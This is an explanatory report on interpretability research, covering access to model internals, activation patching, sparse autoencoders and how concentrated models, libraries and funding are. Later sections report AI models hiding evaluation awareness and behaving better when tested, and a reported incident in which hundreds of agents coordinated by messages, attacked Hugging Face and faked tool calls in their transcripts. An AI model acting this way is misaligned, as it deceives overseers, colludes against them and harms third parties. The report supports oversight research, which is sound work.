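# Who Can Study the Inside of AI Models, and With Which Tools: Concentration and Diversity in Interpretability Research

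## What access to a model's internals means, and what the tools do

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model as it turns input text into output text. Developers design the training process but do not write the procedure a trained model follows, and in most cases they do not know it. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to recover that procedure. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break a network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess.

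To study the inside of a model, a group must be able to see and change the model's internal numbers, and it needs software to do so. Whether the group can see them depends largely on the company that trained the model. The software comes from companies, university groups and individual researchers.

### Weights, activations and gradients

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Its *weights* are the numbers set during training, which define the model and stay the same for every input. *Activations* are the intermediate values the model computes while processing a particular input. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, each token position has a list of 768 numbers called the residual stream, and each of the model's twelve layers reads that list and adds to it. Each layer has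 twelve attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to later ones.

A *gradient* measures how much a chosen output score would change if some weight or activation changed slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights. A researcher can compute the same gradients without adjusting the weights and use them to estimate which internal values matter to an answer.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and sells use of the model through an interface that takes in text and returns text. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) points out that these commercial interfaces give no access to activations or gradients. Some return the model's probabilities for candidate tokens, but developers can restrict those too. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt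 reported getting no token probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash had supplied them. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a January 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, another user reported having to switch off the model's reasoning to get token probabilities.

Secrecy and the hardware needed to run large models both limit who can study them. Anyone may download the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion of them, but few groups own machines that can run it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimate that running a somewhat larger model, with 530 billion weights, takes a terabyte of memory spread over many processors.

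### One experiment, step by step

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced a small task called indirect object identification, which researchers have reused ever since. The model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The sentence names two people, then repeats one as the giver, which leaves the other as the recipient, or indirect object.

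The usual measure of success is the *logit difference*. A logit is the raw score the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities, and the logit difference is Mary's score minus John's. When the difference is above zero, the model favours Mary. Over 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had an average difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name outscored the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

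That much shows that GPT-2 small can do the task. To find out where in the network it does so, researchers use activation patching. Neel Nanda works through an example in TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, the tutorial for an open-source library that he wrote. With Mary as the right name, the experiment goes like this:

1. **Clean run.** The researcher gives the model the sentence above, with "After" in place of "When" and "a bottle of milk" in place of "a drink", and saves the activations. Mary scores 18.09 and John 15.35, a difference of +2.74.
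2. **Altered run.** One word changes, so that Mary now does the giving. The model favours John, and the difference drops to −4.28.
3. **Patched run.** The researcher runs the altered sentence again, but at one layer and one token position overwrites the residual stream with the values saved from the clean run. The rest of the computation carries on from there, and the researcher reads off the new difference.

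The result is easiest to read as a share of the lost ground:

share recovered = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered)

The clean and altered scores are 7.01 apart, so a patch that raises the difference from −4.28 to −0.77 recovers half of that gap. On this scale, 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the same scale.

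The sentence has seventeen tokens, counting a marker at the start, and the model has twelve layers, so a full sweep takes 204 patched runs. In the resulting map, only a patch at the second mention of a name has any effect in the early layers. Heads in layers 7 and 8 then move the information to the last word, and after that only a patch at the last word has an effect. Nanda's notebook patches in the opposite direction, with John as the correct name, but this makes little difference to the map. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* covers four pairs of sentences in both directions, with average scores of 3.55 clean and −3.55 altered, and patching the right position there restores almost the whole gap.

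Nanda explains in *Attribution Patching* that the experiment establishes less than it seems to. It shows where the model holds the information about which name came second, but not what the model does with it. Layers 7 and 8 might pass on the information that this name is a repeat, or they might pass on the name itself, with some later component checking for repeats. Both accounts fit the results. The experiment also does not show how the model recognises that a name should come next, because the two sentences are alike in that respect.

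Wang and colleagues needed many more interventions to reach an answer. They described a circuit of 26 attention heads that finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They also found backup heads, which start copying the right name only after a researcher disables the heads that normally do it.

Backup heads are one reason the direction of a patch can matter a lot. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes patching clean values into an altered run, which shows what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, from patching altered values into a clean run, which shows what is necessary for it. If either of two heads can do a job alone, breaking one changes nothing because the other covers for it, and a researcher who tried only that would conclude that neither head matters. Restoring one in an altered run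 brings the behaviour back and reveals that head's role. If the job needs both heads, restoring one achieves nothing, but breaking one disrupts the behaviour and shows that the head matters.

When patching would take millions of runs instead of 204, researchers can use gradients to approximate the results. Nanda estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the difference between the clean and altered activations by the gradient of the score with respect to that activation. This method needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, to estimate the effect of every possible patch. He estimates that it reduces the computation about 30,000-fold when patching each head at each position of a 100-token text in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. The estimate is decent for small pieces, such as the output of one head, but poor for a whole residual stream,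 so he recommends using it to narrow the search before proper patching.

An outsider with only a commercial interface could calculate the clean and altered scores if the interface returned probabilities for both names, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. They could not do the patched run, which requires reading activations in one run and writing them into another.

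### What a sparse autoencoder yields

Patching tells a researcher which part of the network matters, but the parts can be hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, attribute this to superposition, in which the network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. To separate these features, researchers train a small second network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes a list of activations, say the 768 numbers at one position in GPT-2 small, and approximates it as a sum f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, plus a constant. Each d is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature at this position. Training keeps both the approximation error and the number of active features low, so nearly all the f's are zero for any one token.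 The complete set of features is the feature dictionary for that place in that model. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is strongest, but a label such as "a name that has already appeared" remains a guess until an intervention tests it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applies sparse features to the task described above because GPT-2 small gets some of the sentences right and some wrong. The model's accuracy in that run was 79.7%, compared with 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' work, presumably because the test was stricter. Wang and colleagues counted only whether the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other one.

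### The layers of a toolchain

A study like this draws on several pieces of equipment stacked on one another.

| Layer | What it supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The network under study | GPT-2 small |
| Hosting | Machines that hold the weights and run the model | A researcher's own computer, or a shared service such as NDIF |
| Intervention library | Code that reads and overwrites activations during a run | TransformerLens, NNsight |
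| Feature dictionaries | Sparse autoencoders that someone has already trained | A dictionary for one layer of GPT-2 small |
| Benchmarks | Fixed tasks and scoring rules for comparing methods | Indirect object identification |
| Viewers | Displays of attention patterns, features or circuits | CircuitsVis |

Each of these layers can have one supplier or many. Many groups supply libraries. For example, *reward-lens* (2026) has its own patching functions and is built for reward models, which score other models' answers during training. One team can also supply neighbouring layers. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built both NNsight, a library for writing experiments, and NDIF, a service that runs those experiments on large open-weight models. NNsight can also be used without NDIF, since its experiments can run on a local machine. Feature dictionaries are harder to move between models, because each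 is trained to rewrite the activations of one particular model.

### Five kinds of access

Researchers can have more kinds of access to a model than downloading it or chatting with it. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts access into five categories, and each lets researchers answer a different kind of question.

| Category | What the researcher can do | A question it permits |
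|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send inputs automatically, collect outputs and sometimes token probabilities | How often does the model pick the right name? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen data or rewards | How does its behaviour change after training on a narrow task? |
| Inspecting | Read weights, activations and gradients | At which layer can one first read off which name is the repeat? |
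| Modifying | Change weights or activations during a run | Which heads does the right answer depend on? |
| "Meta" | See training data, snapshots from during training, related models and design details | Did the model copy a worrying behaviour from its data, or generalise to it? |

Researchers who can inspect a model's internals can usually modify them too, but one is possible without the other. Bucknall and Trager note that a researcher can set a component to zero and observe the effect without seeing its original value. A developer could therefore permit some interventions on a closed model while keeping its internal values hidden. This is one form of structured access, in which outsiders use a model through a controlled interface without receiving a copy of its weights.

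Interpretability relies on these two categories more than other safety research does. Bucknall and Trager collected 66 safety papers in April 2023, of which 25 concerned interpretability. Fourteen of the 25 studied models that the researchers' own organisation had built, nine used openly released models, and two combined several kinds of access. None relied on a commercial interface alone. The sample started from the publications of five AI companies and research groups, which biases it towards researchers with internal access. But that bias does not easily explain the lack of interface-only interpretability papers, since the same sample includes five evaluation papers that used only an interface.

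### Concentrated access and concentrated tools

One complaint about interpretability research is that too few people can see inside the important models. Another is that too many people use the same tools. People often conflate the two, but either can be true without the other.

Both are true when a company studies its own closed model with its own private software. Anthropic's interpretability team had such a tool, called Garcon. Nanda credits it as the main inspiration for TransformerLens, which he wrote after leaving the company and finding few similar public tools.

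Even when many people have access to a model, they may study it with the same few tools. Anyone can download GPT-2 small, but if everyone loads it through one library, everyone adopts that library's conventions. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, for example, loads the model with settings that rearrange its internals without changing its output. These settings are a sensible convenience, but a researcher who skips them may see different numbers under the same name.

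The opposite case, narrow access with varied tools, would occur if a developer gave a few embedded assessors access to a closed model's internals and let each use different software. A fault in one assessor's software would then be less likely to mislead them all.

Finally, both access and tools can be spread out. Llama 3.1 8B is small enough for many groups to run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues show code for one intervention on it, which sets three neurons to a high value, in both NNsight and plain PyTorch, the general-purpose library underneath most of this work. Two groups could run the two versions and compare results without asking anyone's permission.

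Limited access and bugs in shared tools need different remedies. Another library helps only groups that can already see the model, while opening a closed model lets more groups study it but leaves them exposed to the same bugs if they all use the same library. Research groups choose a model and a toolchain, often before they have settled on a research question. Tool maintainers choose which models to support and how closely to follow one another's conventions. Funders can pay for one shared library or several competing ones, and for the machines to run them on. Developers of closed models decide who gets access and which of the five kinds they get.

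## Measuring how concentrated access and tools are

A research group that wants to know how much it depends on a few suppliers has to count them. It needs a separate count for each layer of the toolchain and another for access to the models, because the result depends on what it counts.

### The concentration index

Economists measure concentration in a market by squaring each supplier's share and adding up the squares:

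H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

H is 1 when one supplier provides everything and close to 0 when many suppliers each have a very small share. If each study uses exactly one library, H is also the chance that two randomly chosen studies use the same library and so could share a bug. The inverse, 1/H, is the *effective number of suppliers*, the number of equal-sized suppliers that would give the same H.

The table works through an invented example, in which five libraries divide up a field.

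| Library (invented) | Share of studies | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.3600 |
| B | 20% | 0.0400 |
| C | 10% | 0.0100 |
| D | 5% | 0.0025 |
| E | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Total | 100% | 0.4150 |

Since 1/0.415 is about 2.4, this field is roughly as concentrated as one with two or three equally popular libraries, even though it has five. The small libraries barely affect the result. If D and E closed and their users moved to C, the effective number would only fall to 2.3. A merger raises H by twice the product of the two shares, so a merger between A and B would add 0.24 to H and reduce the effective number to about 1.5.

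Some researchers instead report a Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one party has nearly everything. It measures inequality, not the number of suppliers, so it is 0 both for two libraries with half the field each and for fifty libraries with 2% each. The effective number is 2 in the first case and 50 in the second, a large difference for someone worried about shared bugs.

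### Which models researchers study

In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues counted the models used in interpretability papers to help make the case for building NNsight and NDIF. Their figures are now out of date, but people who want to show that the field studies weak models can still cite them.

The team started from the 411 works cited in a review of interpretability research. They dropped papers from before 2019 and anything without experiments, such as surveys and library reports. They also dropped papers that studied only closed models, custom-built models, or models that were not transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and most language models since. That left 184 papers. For each one, they took the largest model studied and looked up its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets about 25%. The scores came from two public leaderboards, averaged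 where both listed the model. The team used models of similar size to estimate scores for models on neither leaderboard, which were mostly relatives of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words.

Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored above 40%. The size gap also grew. In 2019–2020, the median newly released open-weight model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

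The survey drew its papers from one review's reference list, which reflects what the review's writers thought worth citing and probably favours older and better-known work. Because the survey left out papers on closed models, it can't show how much interpretability research happens inside AI companies. Bucknall and Trager's smaller sample, by contrast, was skewed towards researchers with internal access. The survey also didn't record which libraries people used or establish why researchers stuck with small models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the reason was engineering barriers, which NDIF exists to remove. That is plausible, but a small model also lets a researcher run every possible patch with little compute and build on earlier work on the same model, so some of those groups would have chosen GPT-2 small anyway.

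For their July 2026 scoping review, Sawant and Krejčí recorded each source's model architecture, its technique, whether its code was open, and the scale of the models tested. Totals from these records could have updated the earlier figures, but they published none. They do write that most detailed circuit analyses have used small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks, which fits the 2024 survey. This is their judgement from reading the literature rather than a count, though, so nobody can compare it with the 60.6% to see whether things have changed.

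Firm counts exist for one part of the field, research on what language models know about syntax. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on this topic, published up to July 2025. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and the top four models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and a multilingual BERT) account for 62%. Those two figures put H at 0.12 or more, so the literature has at most about eight effective models, and fewer if BERT's close relatives count as one. Methods are much more varied, with over 80 used across the 140 papers that looked at internal mechanisms. However, only 19% of studies did causal testing by intervening on the model.

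BERT had a head start in research on syntax, so the 30% shouldn't be generalized to interpretability as a whole. The review also shows that measured concentration depends on whether one counts results or papers. In one of its analyses, a single study supplies 77% of the accuracy scores on grammatical agreement, but it would count the same as any other study in a tally of papers.

The most recent large count covers all of natural language processing. For *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) had a language model list every model used in each of 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. A hand check of 425 entries found 94.6% of them correct. At least one open-weight large language model was used in 22,883 papers, and the median size was 8 billion weights. The count is a better guide to which models researchers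 can run than to which ones they study internally, because it treats a paper that uses Llama to label data the same as one that patches Llama's activations.

Still, at least one recent interpretability study fits the pattern. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on how models count the letters in a word, covers twelve models with between 2 and 9 billion weights, four each from Alibaba, Google and Meta. All twelve ran in TransformerLens on a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. The study therefore has three effective suppliers when counted by developer and one when counted by library.

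Dong and colleagues also measured how unevenly institutions use each kind of model, which comes closer to measuring access. For open models with more than 70 billion weights, the Gini index across institutions was 0.90 in 2026, against 0.82–0.83 for models of up to 10 billion. Some institutions publish far more than others, so the index is high even for older models such as BERT, which almost anyone can run (about 0.81). Compared with that baseline, use of small open models is now only slightly more concentrated, while use of the largest is clearly more concentrated.

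### Who supplies the open models

Meta's models appear in 15,126 of the papers in Dong and colleagues' audit, Alibaba's in 8,788, Mistral's in 5,359, Google's in 4,372 and DeepSeek's in 3,815. Many papers use models from several developers, so these counts add up to more than the number of papers. If we count each developer's appearance in a paper as one use and ignore developers outside the top five, Meta has 40% of uses and H is 0.26, which gives about 3.8 effective suppliers. Including the smaller developers would raise that number somewhat.

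Closed models are more concentrated. OpenAI's appear in 19,619 papers, Google's in 4,793, Anthropic's in 3,383, and those of all other companies together in 1,716. The same calculation gives about 2.1 effective suppliers.

Alibaba and DeepSeek, the two Chinese companies among the five, account for a third of the open-weight uses. That share understates their present position, because the audit goes back to 2018 and Meta started earlier. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who helped build the OLMo models, gives a timeline of key open-weight releases. For 2023 and 2024 he lists eight: four from Meta, two from Mistral and two from DeepSeek. For 2025 and 2026 he lists ten, and all but OpenAI's gpt-oss are Chinese: DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3, and models from MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. In his separate list of open-weight models used for research, every entry up to mid-2024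 is a Meta model, and every entry from September 2024 on is a version of Qwen.

These lists are one person's selection, and American companies still release weights. Lambert also mentions Google's Gemma 4, Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Muse Spark Open. But a group choosing a strong open model to study today will quite likely choose a Chinese one. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) also observes that American researchers increasingly rely on models from abroad. Ai2 has a stake in this point, since it is a nonprofit that builds open models in the United States and its paper argues for supporting such work.

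Researchers who need training data as well as weights have far fewer suppliers to choose from. Lambert names four that release data and code with their weights: EleutherAI with Pythia, Ai2 with OLMo and Tülu, Hugging Face with SmolLM, and the Marin project. None of the companies that dominate the audit is among them. Concentration in open models therefore depends on the kind of access a research question requires, and a single figure for all open models can't show that difference.

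### Who supplies the libraries, dictionaries and viewers

There seems to be no comparable audit of software, so the best available evidence on libraries is a list of their names. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues discuss pyvene, baukit and Penzai, as well as NNsight and TransformerLens. In August, *MURANO* (2026) introduced another toolkit, for assembling experiments into reusable pipelines.

The list is less diverse than it looks. Pyvene can run on top of NNsight, in which case a fault in NNsight could affect users of both. David Bau wrote baukit and is one of NNsight's developers. All of the older libraries except Penzai are built on PyTorch. Calculating H for libraries would require deciding whether to count names, teams or underlying code, and each choice would give an effective number lower than the number of libraries listed.

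Hosting is even more concentrated. NDIF gets its main computing power from one machine, DeltaAI, at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. One National Science Foundation award supports both NDIF and NNsight, though other grants pay for some of the people. The code is public, so a group with enough hardware can set up its own copy, but such a group has less need for a shared service.

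The developer of a model often also trains the feature dictionaries used to study it. Google trained Gemma Scope, a large open collection of sparse autoencoders, for its own Gemma 2 models. Anthropic trained dictionaries with tens of millions of features for Claude 3 Sonnet. Even if Anthropic released them, outsiders could do little with them without access to Claude's activations. The feature viewer usually cited is Neuronpedia, a website Johnny Lin created for browsing features and the texts that activate them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review of the field, cites both Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia.

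For dictionaries, the useful count is the number trained independently for the same place in the same model, since each dictionary works on a single model. A field-wide share isn't very informative. Ten suppliers with a tenth of all dictionaries each would give H = 0.1. But if each supplier covered a different model, anyone studying a given model would have exactly one supplier.

### Ownership and staff

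The same few people work at several layers. Nanda, who wrote TransformerLens, also helped create Gemma Scope at Google. A group that studies Gemma 2 with TransformerLens and Gemma Scope uses two tools shaped by the same person's habits of thought. This isn't a fault in either tool, but it makes agreement between their results a little less reassuring.

Ownership can also change quickly. Goodfire, a San Francisco company that does interpretability research and sells a product based on it, raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform*, 2026). The investment firm B Capital led the round. The other investors include Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed, Salesforce's venture arm and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google (Chowdhry, *Goodfire*, 2026). Anthropic is also a backer.

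That last detail comes from The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. According to the report, OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI's staff had been investigating how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The price under discussion was at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. Seyfferth (2026), in *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire*, relayed the story in Germany on November 16. A companion piece, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, adds that a partnership was also discussed, and that Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher formerly at OpenAI.

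These reports describe talks, not a completed purchase, but they show a weakness in the index. If OpenAI bought Goodfire, it would take over Goodfire's share of each layer, and H would not change for any layer where OpenAI had no share already. Yet a developer of closed models would then control an interpretability company that a rival developer had funded, and could keep its tools private, as Anthropic did with Garcon. Anyone measuring concentration should therefore record who owns and funds each supplier alongside its share.

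### Downloads, stars and citations

Download counts are the easiest numbers to find, but they are a poor measure of research use. *The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 billion cumulative downloads for Meta's Llama models by April 2025 and 700 million for Alibaba's Qwen by late 2025. An automated job that fetches a model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a laboratory that keeps one copy for twenty researchers adds one. Most downloads presumably have nothing to do with interpretability.

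The ratio between those two totals, about 1.7, is almost the same as the ratio between Meta's and Alibaba's papers in Dong and colleagues' audit. This similarity offers little reassurance, because the download totals come from different months and both comparisons use running totals, which favour the family that started earlier. Neither comparison shows the move towards Qwen that Lambert describes, but counts by year would.

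GitHub, which hosts most of these libraries, lets users bookmark a project by giving it a star. Starring takes almost no effort, and people rarely remove a star when they stop using the software, so star counts don't measure current use. Private tools have no stars, so a ranking by stars also leaves out those that company teams use internally.

Citation counts can overstate or understate how much a tool is used. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite TransformerLens, pyvene and baukit because they compared NNsight's speed with theirs, but a citation count would make each comparison look like adoption. A team can also use a library for months and never cite it. Similarly, a review's citations of Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia show that specialists know of them, but not how many groups rely on them.

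A better count would apply Dong and colleagues' method to tools, recording which library, dictionary and host each experiment in the papers ran on. Where a study used several, each could get an equal share of the credit, so that a paper comparing ten libraries doesn't outweigh one that depends on a single library. This would still miss companies' unpublished work on their own closed models.

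## Tracing how access and tools decide which questions get asked

Researchers choose among the questions they have some hope of answering. A group that cannot see a model's internals drops certain questions at the start, often without writing them down. Cost makes some of the remaining questions more attractive, the method limits what the group can find, and the model's owner may limit what the group can publish.

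The table sets some typical questions against the least access each one needs.

| Question | Least access needed | Who can ask it |
|---|---|---|
| How does a small circuit work, such as the one that picks "Mary"? | Activations, and the means to change them, in any open-weight model | Anyone with an ordinary computer |
| How does a skill form? | Snapshots from during training, and the training data | Anyone, for Pythia or OLMo; otherwise the developer |
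| What does chat training change inside a model? | Weights from before and after that training | Anyone, if the developer releases both versions |
| Does a frontier model write that it suspects a test? | Its full written reasoning | The developer, and outsiders allowed to read the reasoning |
| Does it recognise a test without writing so? | That model's activations | The developer, and embedded assessors with that access |
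| Does recognising a test change what it does? | The means to edit its reasoning or its activations | The same people |
| Would a model involved in an incident behave worse in other circumstances? | The ability to run that same model | Whoever holds its weights, and anyone they let in |

Researchers can use any open-weight model to learn how a small circuit works, but looking inside Llama won't show them whether Claude can tell when it is being tested.

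### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave differently in each. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass, but the testers will learn little about how it treats customers.

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some write that the situation looks like a test. Anyone who can read the reasoning can count these remarks, but not the cases where the model recognises a test and writes nothing about it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, which used classifiers on the model's activations and a tool that turns activations into text. Anthropic found unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. If those are separate cases, someone with only the text would have missed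 about eight in nine cases of awareness.

Apollo Research tests frontier models for deception and argues for more access for evaluators like itself, but the figures come from Anthropic. A more serious doubt is that a classifier might respond to text that merely sounds artificial. A researcher has to intervene to check this, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Steering is one way to do that. The researcher runs the model on two nearly identical prompts, one calling a scenario fictional and the other calling it real, and subtracts one set of activations from the other. The difference is a direction *v* that may stand for "this is a test". During the actual evaluation, the researcher replaces each activation *h* at a chosen layer with

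h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the push.

Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising the tests. Steering raised the rate to roughly 8%. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, describes what seems to be the same experiment in more detail, and the effect looks smaller. Most settings gave rates between 0 and 5%, and only some directions reached 8–9%, still below the previous model's rate of about 11%. Steering along random directions did not bring the misbehaviour back, so disturbing the model was not enough by itself to cause the effect. But the experiment does not establish a single true rate of misbehaviour that the tests had hidden.

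Apollo Research and OpenAI studied the same question in OpenAI's o3 by editing its written reasoning. When they removed remarks about being in an evaluation, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Editing a model's reasoning requires more access than an ordinary commercial interface gives, but much less than studying its activations does. Outsiders with this access could learn whether awareness affects a model's behaviour without seeing its internals, but they would need the internals to find awareness that the model never writes down.

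Anthropic's staff can keep asking that question about each new model. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that the company's own analysis of activations had found significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5. This awareness was not always visible in the model's reasoning.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity benchmark with tens of thousands of AI agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 then attacked Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open-weight models. OpenAI agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300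 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had to rely on AI agents to read most of this material.

The investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI told METR that after the incident it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", so its own researchers could not query it either. This was a sensible precaution after the model had organised a break-in, but it also ended any experiments on it. The investigators could not, for instance, take a transcript up to the point where an agent found the message board, remove the messages, and see whether the agent still joined the attack.

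They could not read its activations either. The weights and the input text determine the activations, so running a saved transcript through the model again would largely reproduce them, even if nobody recorded them at the time. METR had the transcripts, with small gaps, and OpenAI had the weights.

Activations would have been useful because the agents were trying to tamper with the written record. METR found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts, all on a small scale, and could not rule out better-hidden attempts. Henry argues that reading the model's internals would at least not depend on what the agents chose to write. He concedes that the tools are young and that his own classifiers detect that a concept is present, not an intention. Even with full access, the investigators might have learned little about why the agents acted as they did.

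The evidence of which questions were dropped is unusually good here, because METR had already published a list of what such an investigation could cover. Six of the seven questions it agreed with OpenAI closely match that list, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed. Three topics from the list fell outside the agreed scope: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The first visit was due to last only two days, so lack of time may explain some of these omissions. But answering the question about other circumstances requires running the model, and answering the one about training requires its training history.

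### How sparse autoencoders spread

Even when access is unrestricted, a tool can steer research by making one kind of study much easier than others. Sparse autoencoders are the clearest case. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) used one to break down the activations of a tiny one-layer language model into features that were much easier to interpret than its neurons. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted the method, hoping it would make any activation readable to a person and so simplify almost everything else in the field.

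Sparse autoencoders also suited the way researchers work. Researchers did not have to decide in advance which concept to look for, and training produced two convenient numbers, the approximation error and the number of active features. A team could propose a new design, show that it had a lower error with the same number of active features, and publish. But because nobody has a list of a model's true features, the team could not tell how low the error had to be for the features to be good enough to use. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on this research and later judged that it had learned little in the first six months about whether its original hope was sound.

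Ready-made dictionaries then became available through Google's Gemma Scope and the Neuronpedia website, so a student could type in a sentence and see which features responded without first paying to train a dictionary. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, written around the end of 2024, Daniel Tan describes joining what he calls the "SAE bandwagon". He built a viewer for circuits made of sparse features at a hackathon, then worked on extending such circuits in a training programme under Nanda. He later looked for the circuit that makes Gemma 2B refuse requests and found little of interest.

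The available dictionaries suited some questions better than others. Google trained even the Gemma Scope dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma 2 on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, with no real conversations. They were better suited to studying how the model represents place names than to studying refusal. Tan reports that dictionaries trained on a base model, which has not yet had chat training, revealed nothing interesting about refusal, and that others later confirmed this. A student who got this result might conclude that refusal is a bad topic, even though part of the problem was the text someone else had chosen for training the dictionary.

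### DeepMind's test and withdrawal

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team reported on whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task that also mattered to people outside interpretability. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt.

The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and outputs "harmful" if the total is above some threshold. A dense probe uses every number in the activation, while the rival method used only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. Smith and colleagues expected the second method to do better on unfamiliar prompts because it would have fewer chances to pick up accidental cues.

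They worked with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, mostly at layer 20, and trained on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from training.

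The dense probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single feature could not fit the training data. About twenty features fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

One more experiment helps explain the failure. An autoencoder splits each activation x into an approximation x̂ and a leftover error e, so that

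x = x̂ + e

A dense probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations. Some of the information about harmful intent was therefore in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

Sparse autoencoders had one success, which was to reveal formatting differences between the harmful and harmless datasets, such as prompts that ended in brackets. A probe could have used these to tell the datasets apart without detecting harm. The team removed the differences before comparing the methods, which probably helped the dense probe. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could spot such problems about as well. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent. But Smith and colleagues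 also cite other groups' poor results in steering models and in removing knowledge from them.

One task on one model could not settle the matter, and Smith and colleagues did not claim it did. They thought the run of disappointing results was stronger evidence, because a real breakthrough should be easier to turn into a practical success. They gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, kept them for exploring puzzling behaviour, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

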